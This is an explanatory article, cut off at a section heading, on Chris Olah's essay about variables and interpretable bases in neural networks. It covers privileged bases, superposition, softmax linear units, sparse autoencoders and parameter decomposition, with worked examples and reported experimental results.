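# Chris Olah's essay on variables and interpretable bases in neural networks

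## The argument that a network must be split into variables

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, how it computes its answers. On 27 June 2022 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a short essay on the subject, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. It accompanied a longer technical paper on softmax linear units, a design change meant to make a network's inner parts easier to read. The essay, which Olah calls an informal note, contains no experiments. Olah compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, and concludes that finding the separately understandable pieces of the network's internal state is arguably the central task of the field.

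A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the old one, mostly by taking weighted sums. The weights are the network's parameters. Training sets these parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the layers compute, called activations, change with the input. A layer with 1,000 activations produces a vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed vector, which may lie along one coordinate or mix several, such as 0.6 of coordinate 12 plus 0.8 of coordinate 90. In some layers the individual coordinates have a special status, and researchers call them neurons.

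In the analogy with software, a network's parameters are the binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code and that usually lacks the programmer's variable names and comments. The architecture (the number of layers and the kind of operation each performs) is the processor or interpreter that runs the binary. Activations are the program's memory, and a neuron or a meaningful direction is a variable, a place in memory that holds one thing. The interpretability researcher is the reverse engineer, who has the binary and the machine but no source code. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), which Olah mainly wrote, had already likened weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to registers or variables.

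Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can understand a network by checking what it does on every possible input, because there are far too many inputs.
2. Code makes the check unnecessary. It is a finite description of what a program does on all inputs, and a network's parameters are a finite description too.
3. An operation such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for.
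4. In the same way, a parameter means nothing until one understands the activations that it connects.
5. A layer's activations form a vector with so many dimensions that nobody can survey its possible values either.
6. So one has to break the activations into pieces that make sense one at a time.

### Too many inputs to check

The size of an input space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Machine-learning researchers call this the curse of dimensionality and usually treat it as an obstacle to learning, since a network can't be trained on an exponential amount of data. Olah points out that it is also an obstacle for the person studying the network, who doesn't have an exponential amount of time. For example, a language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

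Researchers can avoid this problem by studying toy networks with very few inputs, or by studying a network's behaviour only near a single input. Saliency maps roughly do the latter when they mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. Neither approach explains a large network as a whole.

A more serious objection is that almost all of those 10⁴⁷ prompts are gibberish, so it may be enough to understand the network on realistic inputs, which occupy a much smaller region called the data manifold. Olah was once quite invested in this approach but gave it up because the smaller region is still enormous. For example, an arbitrary object could enter a natural photograph from any side and the result would still be a natural photograph. Each such change is another dimension along which realistic images vary. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but it is hard to see how the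 number of dimensions could be low for images or language.

A finite description doesn't guarantee that a network can be understood, since a lookup table is also finite. Olah grants that the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but replies that operating systems are also very large and people have often managed to understand them eventually. On this view, nobody should expect a short explanation or a standard recipe, and the work should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

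### What a single weight means

The claim that a weight needs context is the best supported step, because anyone who inspects a network's weights encounters the problem. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Voss and colleagues studied, the weights between two layers form an array with four indices: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small grid of numbers, which one can't begin to interpret without knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. For example, the weights into one car-detecting neuron make it respond to windows in the upper part of the image and wheels below them.

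Olah acknowledges some circularity here, because x and y help explain the program's operations but ultimately get their meaning from what those operations do with them. Reverse engineers handle this by guessing what a few variables mean and revising their guesses. A program acts on one long stretch of memory, so they must also decide where one variable stops and the next begins before they can name any.

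Splitting a network's state into the right variables can greatly reduce how much there is to explain. If a layer's state consists of 30 independent on-off variables, someone who knows the variables needs 30 explanations, while someone who sees only the state as a whole faces 2³⁰ possibilities, about 1.07 billion. This saving depends on the variables being independent. If the meaning of each variable shifted with the value of each of the others, there would also be 435 pairs to explain, and if it depended on all the others at once, the saving would disappear.

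Olah argues that understanding a network requires coherent variables. Many researchers would instead emphasize modularity, the division of a network into blocks with separate jobs, but Olah thinks this only makes understanding easier. He compares this to code: a program written as one giant function is unpleasant to read, but one whose memory doesn't divide into variables with stable meanings is terrifying. He adds that interpretable features (the units into which a network's activations divide) would give the ultimate modularity, because each parameter would then connect just two features and one could read it alone.

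That last remark narrows the disagreement but doesn't fully settle it. If good variables are a kind of modularity, the argument works only if the network is modular at a fine grain. Olah has shown only that the network need not be modular in large blocks.

### The exception for attention-only transformers

Olah allows that the argument doesn't apply to a few networks. Some functions in a program are simple enough to describe by their arguments and return value, with no variables in between, and attention-only transformers are the equivalent among networks. Transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, have attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied small attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, in *A Mathematical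 Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

In a model with one layer of attention, the score for each possible next token is the sum of a term from the current token and a term from each head. A head's term depends on two matrices. One gives how strongly each token attends to each earlier token, before normalisation. The other gives how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. This second matrix is the product U·H·E, where E turns tokens into vectors, H is what the head does to those vectors, and U turns the results into scores. Both matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and the intermediate vectors no longer appear. Since people know what tokens are, every entry has a meaning. The entries describe patterns such as "keep … in mind". They also reveal mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay"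 must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

Elhage and colleagues concluded, with caveats, that they had put all the parameters into a "contextualized and understandable" form. A single expanded matrix has around 2.5 billion entries, too many to hold in one's head. In a two-layer model, the first layer's heads change where the second layer's heads attend, so the simple account is incomplete. Attention is also a share of a fixed total, so when one token receives more, the others receive less.

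The fixed total is a bigger problem than a footnote suggests. Suppose a text contains "red" or "blue", then "hot" or "cold", and the right next word is "yes" after red-hot and blue-cold and "no" after the other two pairs. None of the four words favours either answer by itself, so adding up separate word effects cannot get all four cases right. A one-layer model with two heads can get them right. When "blue" is present, the first head attends to it and contributes nothing; otherwise it turns "hot" into "yes" and "cold" into "no". When "red" is present, the second head ignores the last word; otherwise it gives the opposite answers. To understand what the first head's entry linking "hot" to "yes" does, one must also know that "blue" switches it off.

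Large weights in a real model can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer, but its clearest example concerns the direct path from the current token to the prediction, which attention-only models also have. The strongest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. This is probably because 4,096 tokens are connected through vectors of only 256 dimensions, so the model can't set each connection separately, and some large connections are by-products that others usually outweigh. Both useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output hardly hurt the model's predictions, but identifying them required measurements over about 537 million tokens of text. Olah,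 Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had already called such weights a central issue for explaining a model in general rather than one example at a time.

The exception is therefore smaller than it looked in 2022. Understanding both ends of a weight is necessary, but one also needs data to tell whether the weight matters. Olah set aside realistic inputs as too numerous to survey, but a sample of them can be used to sort weights.

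### Splitting the weights instead

Someone who ultimately wants to understand a network's parameters could try to divide them up directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with a method called parameter decomposition. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, plus a small remainder. Each piece takes the component of the incoming activations along v and outputs a proportional amount along u. An optimiser searches for pieces such that each input needs only a few, and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. A second network learns to predict which pieces each input needs.

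The model was small, with 67 million parameters and four layers. The method used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets. With just the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Removing the worst combination of "unneeded" pieces found by a short search changed the predictions moderately, and removing the worst found by a long search ruined them.

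One case shows that a neat explanation can mislead. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six pieces of the model switched on, the probability was 0.895. Those pieces suggested a simple explanation in which one path carries the information that "princess" is female and another detects the verb. But when an adversary chose how far to switch the other pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. An explanation needed 150 pieces to partly withstand this test.

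This does not really get round the claim that parameters make sense only through activations. Every piece has a v that it reads and a u that it writes, which are both directions in activation space, and the researchers worked out what a piece does by looking at the inputs on which it matters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that weights alone don't determine the pieces, because one matrix can be decomposed in many ways. Cao and colleagues tied each piece to a feature of the activations and compared their method with Goodfire's on single matrices from larger models. A language model acting as judge had to spot the odd one out among five text examples, four of which activated the same piece. On Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, the judge succeeded 57% of the time with their pieces and 22% with Goodfire's, compared with 20% for guessing.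 Cao and colleagues ran Goodfire's method themselves, so it might do better than this, but the result favours Olah's premise. The other obstacle to decomposing larger models is the amount of computation required, which *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes to reduce by decomposing only what the network uses on a chosen set of inputs.

### What the comparison with programs assumes

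People understand programs that have too many possible inputs to check, and they do it by dividing memory into variables. If a network's activations could be divided in the same way, that would be enough to understand the network without checking every input. But the analogy doesn't show that this is the only way, and calling the division the "central task" requires something close to that stronger claim.

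The analogy also does not show that a trained network has such parts. Programs have variables because a programmer put them there, whereas training adjusts parameters to reduce prediction errors and does not require pieces that a person could understand separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge relying on the same assumption. They assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and note in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Their 205 pieces out of 10,000 are some evidence that such mechanisms do exist, though the fit is rough.

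Designers can also train a language model to have readable parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then found small circuits whose neurons often matched natural concepts. For ordinary networks, Olah finds a different reason for hope in the analogy with computer hardware. Processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together, and some network layers may similarly encourage features to line up with single neurons.

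## When individual neurons have a special status

Most bytes hold a single thing, such as a letter or a small number. A programmer could instead use the eight bits for eight unrelated facts, but reading one of them would take extra instructions. Olah gives two reasons for the simple layout: programmers find it easier to think about, and hardware often makes it more efficient. Only the hardware reason applies to neural networks, since no programmer arranges the activations. In a network, the activation function plays the role of the hardware. Many layers apply this nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which is why Olah expects features to line up with single neurons.

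### What makes a basis privileged

A basis is a set of directions that can be combined in exactly one way to produce any given activation vector. A layer's coordinates provide one basis, but there are infinitely many others. A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training process treats it differently from a rotated version of it.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper that the essay accompanied, explains when the architecture gives individual neurons no special status. Suppose a layer computes h = Wx from its input x, and the next layer computes Vh. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace W with MW and V with VM⁻¹. The activations become Mh, which may look completely different, but the output is still VM⁻¹MWx = VWx. So there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate of h to mean anything by itself. The same is true of word embeddings,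 the vectors that represent words, so researchers have to search them for meaningful directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

If the layer applies a function f to each coordinate before passing the result on, the same change makes the output VM⁻¹f(MWx), and in general M no longer cancels. If f is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, M cancels for every possible h only if it reorders the neurons or rescales them by positive amounts. Any other change of basis gives a different function, so the neurons' own basis is privileged.

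In a two-dimensional example, let feature A be the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. A rotation by 45 degrees turns A into (0.71, 0.71) and B into (−0.71, 0.71). Rotating back recovers both. But if a ReLU is applied before rotating back, it changes the rotated B to (0, 0.71), which rotates back to (0.5, 0.5), an equal mix of A and B. A is still recovered because both of its rotated coordinates are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them.

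A later layer could partly repair the damage. As long as only one feature is present at a time, a linear map can distinguish (1, 0) from (0.5, 0.5) and output the right amount of each feature. When both are present, however, the rotated sum is (0, 1.41), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating it back gives (1, 1). Because that is exactly twice (0.5, 0.5), the same linear map would output twice the correct amount of B and no A.

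This makes features more likely to align with neurons, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) stresses that it doesn't guarantee that they will. A feature could also have a neuron to itself and still make no sense to a person. An activation function is enough to establish that a basis is privileged, but it takes experiments to show whether features align with that basis and whether people can understand the aligned features.

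### Whether features line up with neurons

An early experiment suggested that individual neurons have no special status. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the images that most strongly activated single neurons in two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. They then did the same for random directions, which mix all the neurons of a layer. Both searches found sets of images with something in common. One neuron, for example, was most active for digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction was most active for digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

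This was a judgement by eye of only the images at the top of each ranking. Those images will probably resemble one another whatever the direction, because a trained classifier tends to give similar images similar activations.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement with a count of the concepts that neurons detected. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the regions where it was most active and the marked regions exceeded 4% of their combined area. This threshold was low, but it was the same for neurons and for random directions. In a layer of 256 neurons from a network that classified scenes, a random rotation reduced the number of different concepts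 detected by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

That is good evidence against the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues, at least for this kind of network. But the test measures alignment and understandability together, because a neuron devoted to a feature missing from the list of concepts would score zero.

The rotation hardly affected the network's accuracy, which was 51.7% after Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above the rotated one and 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) seem to have found the opposite in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They rotated a layer of a small image classifier, froze it, retrained the layers above it, then repeated this for the next layer up. Accuracy fell about as far as if they had never trained the frozen layers.

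The two results differ because the rotations were applied at different points. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations after the nonlinearity, so the next layer's weights could rotate them back. Brown and colleagues rotated them before it, as in the example with A and B, and no later layer could fully undo the effect. Their experiment shows that the network depends on its basis, but not that each neuron holds one feature, because a network whose neurons each mixed several features in some particular way would be harmed by the rotation too.

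Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random starting points, pairing each neuron in one with a counterpart in the other. Making the networks wider did not improve the match. Except among the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of different vision networks align better than chance. These findings are compatible, because neurons can match better than random directions do and still be far from a one-to-one correspondence. If every network learned the same features and represented each with its own neuron, the match ought to be much closer.

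Olah concedes that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues mention one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. But *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that features may not align with neurons even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If two features rarely occur together, mixing them rarely causes an error, so training puts little pressure on the network to separate them. In the example above, the error that a later layer could not repair arose only when A and B were both present.

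A neuron may respond to a mixture of variables because the computation uses that mixture. To multiply x by y, for example, a small network can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. Each neuron then responds to x + y or x − y. Someone who expected separate neurons for x and y would call these neurons polysemantic, although there are only two quantities to represent. But x + y and x − y could also be considered the real features, so it is hard to test whether neurons align with features without first deciding what counts as a feature.

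### Outliers in the residual stream

By the definition above, a transformer's residual stream should not have a privileged basis. The residual stream is the running sum of vectors through which the layers pass information to one another. Layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, so its coordinates should be arbitrary. In practice, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

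In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why. Their model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value ever went above 6 or below −6 in a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

To avoid relying on such a threshold, they measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the average squared deviation. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If every feature pointed in a random direction, each feature's values across the coordinates would be roughly normally distributed, and so would their sum. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis, although a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that there is none. The kurtosis of the model's activations was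 far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

One possible cause of the outliers was LayerNorm, which rescales the vector before it enters a layer. LayerNorm treats coordinates separately in small ways, such as giving each its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that works identically in any rotated basis, and the outliers remained. Another possible cause was the limited precision with which computers store numbers. But rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its predictions, which suggests that the exact coordinates did not matter for precision.

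They then built rotations into two models before training. In one, every layer used the same rotation when reading from and writing to the residual stream. In the other, each read or write had its own rotation. Both models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, and kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with a shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computations. With separate rotations, only slight traces of them remained. So the extreme values arise when many layers work in the same basis, and they aren't necessary for good performance.

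This left the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and does so in the same way in any basis. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, also rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradient, so it gives the coordinates in which the weights are stored a special status. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but did not test it.

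In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters using different optimisers. One of these, their own OrthoAdam, applies a random rotation to the gradients, rescales them as Adam does and rotates the result back. In most runs they also replaced LayerNorm with a normalisation that has a single scale for all coordinates, and let attention heads attend to nothing. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

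| Optimiser | Normalisation | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | single scale | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum | single scale | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | single scale | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | single scale | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | single scale | standard | 323.0 | 27.3 |

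The SGD models needed eight times as much training. The first four rows are strong evidence that Adam causes outliers, and OrthoAdam removes them with almost no drawback. But the last two show that Adam isn't the only cause, because the outliers return without Adam when the model uses ordinary LayerNorm or ordinary attention. This also limits what Elhage and colleagues could conclude about LayerNorm. They removed it while still using Adam, and if either is enough to produce outliers, removing only one won't eliminate them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) instead kept Adam and greatly reduced extreme activations by changing the architecture.

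A privileged coordinate doesn't necessarily represent anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outliers are by-products of training, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether residual-stream coordinates carry information that random directions lack. They took several linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, picked the coordinate that correlated best with each one, and checked the correlation on new examples. They repeated this after a random rotation, and again after a rotation chosen to give the best possible match.

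Across 12 language models, correlations were on average 0.02 to 0.05 higher for the original coordinates than for the random ones, depending on the kind of property. The original coordinates also matched those of other models slightly better (0.27 versus 0.25). The best rotation did much better than either. The advantage in matches between models was close to zero before training and grew during training. The residual stream is therefore weakly aligned with its original coordinates, but most of the information about these properties lies along other directions.

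### Designing networks with readable neurons

If the architecture affects how features line up with neurons, a designer can try to strengthen the effect. Elhage and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function for MLP layers. SoLU multiplies each coordinate by its softmax value. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU leaves the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged but turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter as long. It therefore shrinks a feature spread over many neurons more than a feature on one neuron.

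By itself, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it removed this penalty. To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, evaluators looked at about 20 text passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. One neuron, for example, responded to numbers only when they gave a count of people. In models of 1 to 40 layers, evaluators found a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%. With 60 neurons from each model, the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

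The LayerNorm that restored performance also undermined the result. It scales short vectors back up, so a spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk can influence later layers again. Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and found that many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before. This check was informal, but it suggests that SoLU hid some features instead of giving them their own neurons. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure too, because it relied on strong activations, which are a poor guide to what a neuron does when it is only weakly active. The comparison by Szegedy and colleagues has the same weakness.

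Gao and colleagues restricted the connections instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, eventually leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This gives even the residual stream a privileged basis, because a rotation would make many of the zero weights nonzero. The sparsity also makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

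The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. When they removed only a task's circuit, the model did much worse on that task.

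The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A different circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make that mistake, and correctly predicting an unfamiliar failure is better evidence of understanding than finding a plausible label for a neuron.

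Even in these models, some components of the circuits responded to other things in the wider training data. The approach is also far less efficient than SoLU. Making the weights sparser worsens predictions unless the model also grows, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. To explain ordinary models, they have also trained sparse models alongside them, with learned maps between the two sets of activations, but the results are still preliminary.

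## How superposition moved the search from neurons to learned features

Polysemantic neurons, which Olah's essay treats as an unsolved problem, seem to be the normal case in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so it can't be treated as a variable. The superposition hypothesis explains why training might produce such neurons, and implies that the separate features may still exist as directions that combine many neurons.

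### Why features might share neurons

Most features worth detecting are absent from most text. Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data, so a neuron reserved for it would be inactive on nearly all tokens.

A space with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with n, so a layer could represent far more features than it has neurons by giving each its own direction. These features would interfere with one another, so when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. Suppose the cosine between any two directions is either 0.1 or −0.1, at random. A single active feature of strength 1 then causes false readings of at most 0.1, which a ReLU with a small negative bias can remove. With 100 such features active, the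 false readings typically reach about 1, as large as a real signal.

The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension to store them in. A network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This works perfectly if at most one feature is active. If both equal 1, h is 0 and both recovered values are 0. Alternatively, the network can store only x₁ and always output the average value of x₂.

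Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average squared error is p²/3 if the features share the dimension and p/3 − p²/4 if the network drops x₂. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 5%, sharing makes the error about 19 times smaller. *Toy Models of Superposition* found abrupt switches between such strategies in trained networks too. Without the ReLU, sharing would never be worthwhile, because nothing would filter out the interference.

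### A toy model with five neurons

The hidden value h in this example is not a neuron, because no activation function acts on it. To see what happens to neurons, *Toy Models of Superposition* also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x contains 10 features and h contains 5 neurons. W holds the weights from features to neurons, Wᵀ uses the same weights in the opposite direction, and b is a bias for each feature. The researchers trained each network to make x′ match x, weighting the squared error on the i-th feature by 0.75ⁱ, so each feature matters three-quarters as much as the one before. At each rate of feature activity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

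| How often each feature is active | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| About 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| About 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, the three most important features have their own neurons and the next three features share two neurons. One of those three features activates the first shared neuron, another activates the second, and the third activates both. In the last row, every feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs.

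The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to real networks, because the toy model only has to copy its input. The hidden ReLU only hinders that task, and the network would bypass it if the hidden layer had a bias. But the trend is clear, and a feature as rare as Arabic script is far toward the polysemantic end.

Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found this in models where only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. They explained it using a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present. Each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A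 and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This persuaded them to stop trying to make language models monosemantic by design, as with softmax linear units, and to look for features in ordinary models after training.

### From a basis to a dictionary

The essay's title refers to the importance of interpretable bases. A basis of a 512-dimensional space has exactly 512 directions, so if a layer with 512 dimensions represents 5,000 features, no basis can give each feature its own direction. Researchers need a dictionary, which is a set with more directions than the space has dimensions.

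Unlike a basis, a dictionary allows many ways to write the same activation vector. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (1, 1) could be one unit of each of the first two or about 1.41 units of the third. The usual choice is the explanation with the fewest active features, which here is the third direction alone. That choice is wrong if the first two features were present together, so the method depends on that being rare.

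In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes two things people mean when they say a network spreads information over many neurons. They may mean composition, where independent features combine to describe an object, or superposition, where features share neurons because few of them occur together.

Four colours and four shapes make 16 kinds of object. Eight on-off neurons, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any single object, and someone who understands those eight understands all 16 combinations. Four neurons would also be enough if each object had an arbitrary four-bit code. But then no neuron would mean "red" or "square", and a later neuron generally couldn't pick out all the red objects with a weighted sum.

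The two strategies trade off because a layer has a limited number of states. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ states, and n features that can occur in any combination need 2ⁿ, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature can occur at a time, the layer can represent about 2ᵐ features. Real features probably fall between these extremes. For example, 1,000 features with at most three active at once have about 167 million combinations, so 28 neurons have enough states in principle, though a simple network might not be able to decode them.

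The argument about variables depends on composition, which keeps the number of explanations small, but not on the features forming a basis. So superposition undermines the title's emphasis on interpretable bases more than the essay's main claim, although the features interfere with each other and so are only approximately separate.

### Learning the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary from a large sample of activations. Bricken and colleagues used this version:

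f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The vector x contains the layer's activations, and b_d is a learned offset that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The encoder, Wₑ, has a row for each feature and measures how well x matches each row. The bias bₑ sets a threshold for each match, and the ReLU sets any match below it to zero. The result, f, lists how active each feature is. The decoder, W_d, has a column for each feature, which is that feature's direction. The output, x̂, is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's activity in f, plus b_d.

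The first part of the loss penalises differences between x̂ and x. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total activity of the features. Each decoder column has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink this second part by making the activities tiny and the columns long.

Finding the sparsest explanation exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues saw the sparse autoencoder's simplicity as an advantage, because a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself couldn't use.

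*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using sparse autoencoders trained on 8 billion activation vectors. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, but most of the analysis concerned one with 4,096. One of the researchers scored features and neurons from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The score reflected how specific the rater's explanation of a unit was and whether it fitted both the inputs that activated the unit and the tokens the unit promoted. Unlike the earlier test of softmax linear units, this one sampled weak activations as well as strong ones. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater typically couldn't guess what a neuron represented. The sample was small, with 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons.

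One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 81% of the tokens that activated it and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the SAE was trained only on activations, not on their effect on predictions. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's.

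An automated test was less convincing. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions were better for features than for neurons, but the median score was even higher for features from a transformer with randomly shuffled weights. Many of those features responded to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The human ratings, unlike this test, favoured the trained model.

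The dictionary also left out part of what the layer does. When the researchers replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. Both figures probably overstate how much the dictionaries capture, because the baseline is a model with the MLP layer deleted, and even a small MLP recovers much of the lost performance.

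Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the core results on another one-layer model and checked how the features related to neurons. About 4% of the features were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The other 92% were spread over many neurons.

Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Some of these SAEs have as many as a million features. Most penalise the number of active features instead of their total activity, so the penalty no longer weakens features that should be active. Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* describes SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the company had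 by then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), however, presented a new variant.

### Why circuit tracing uses transcoders

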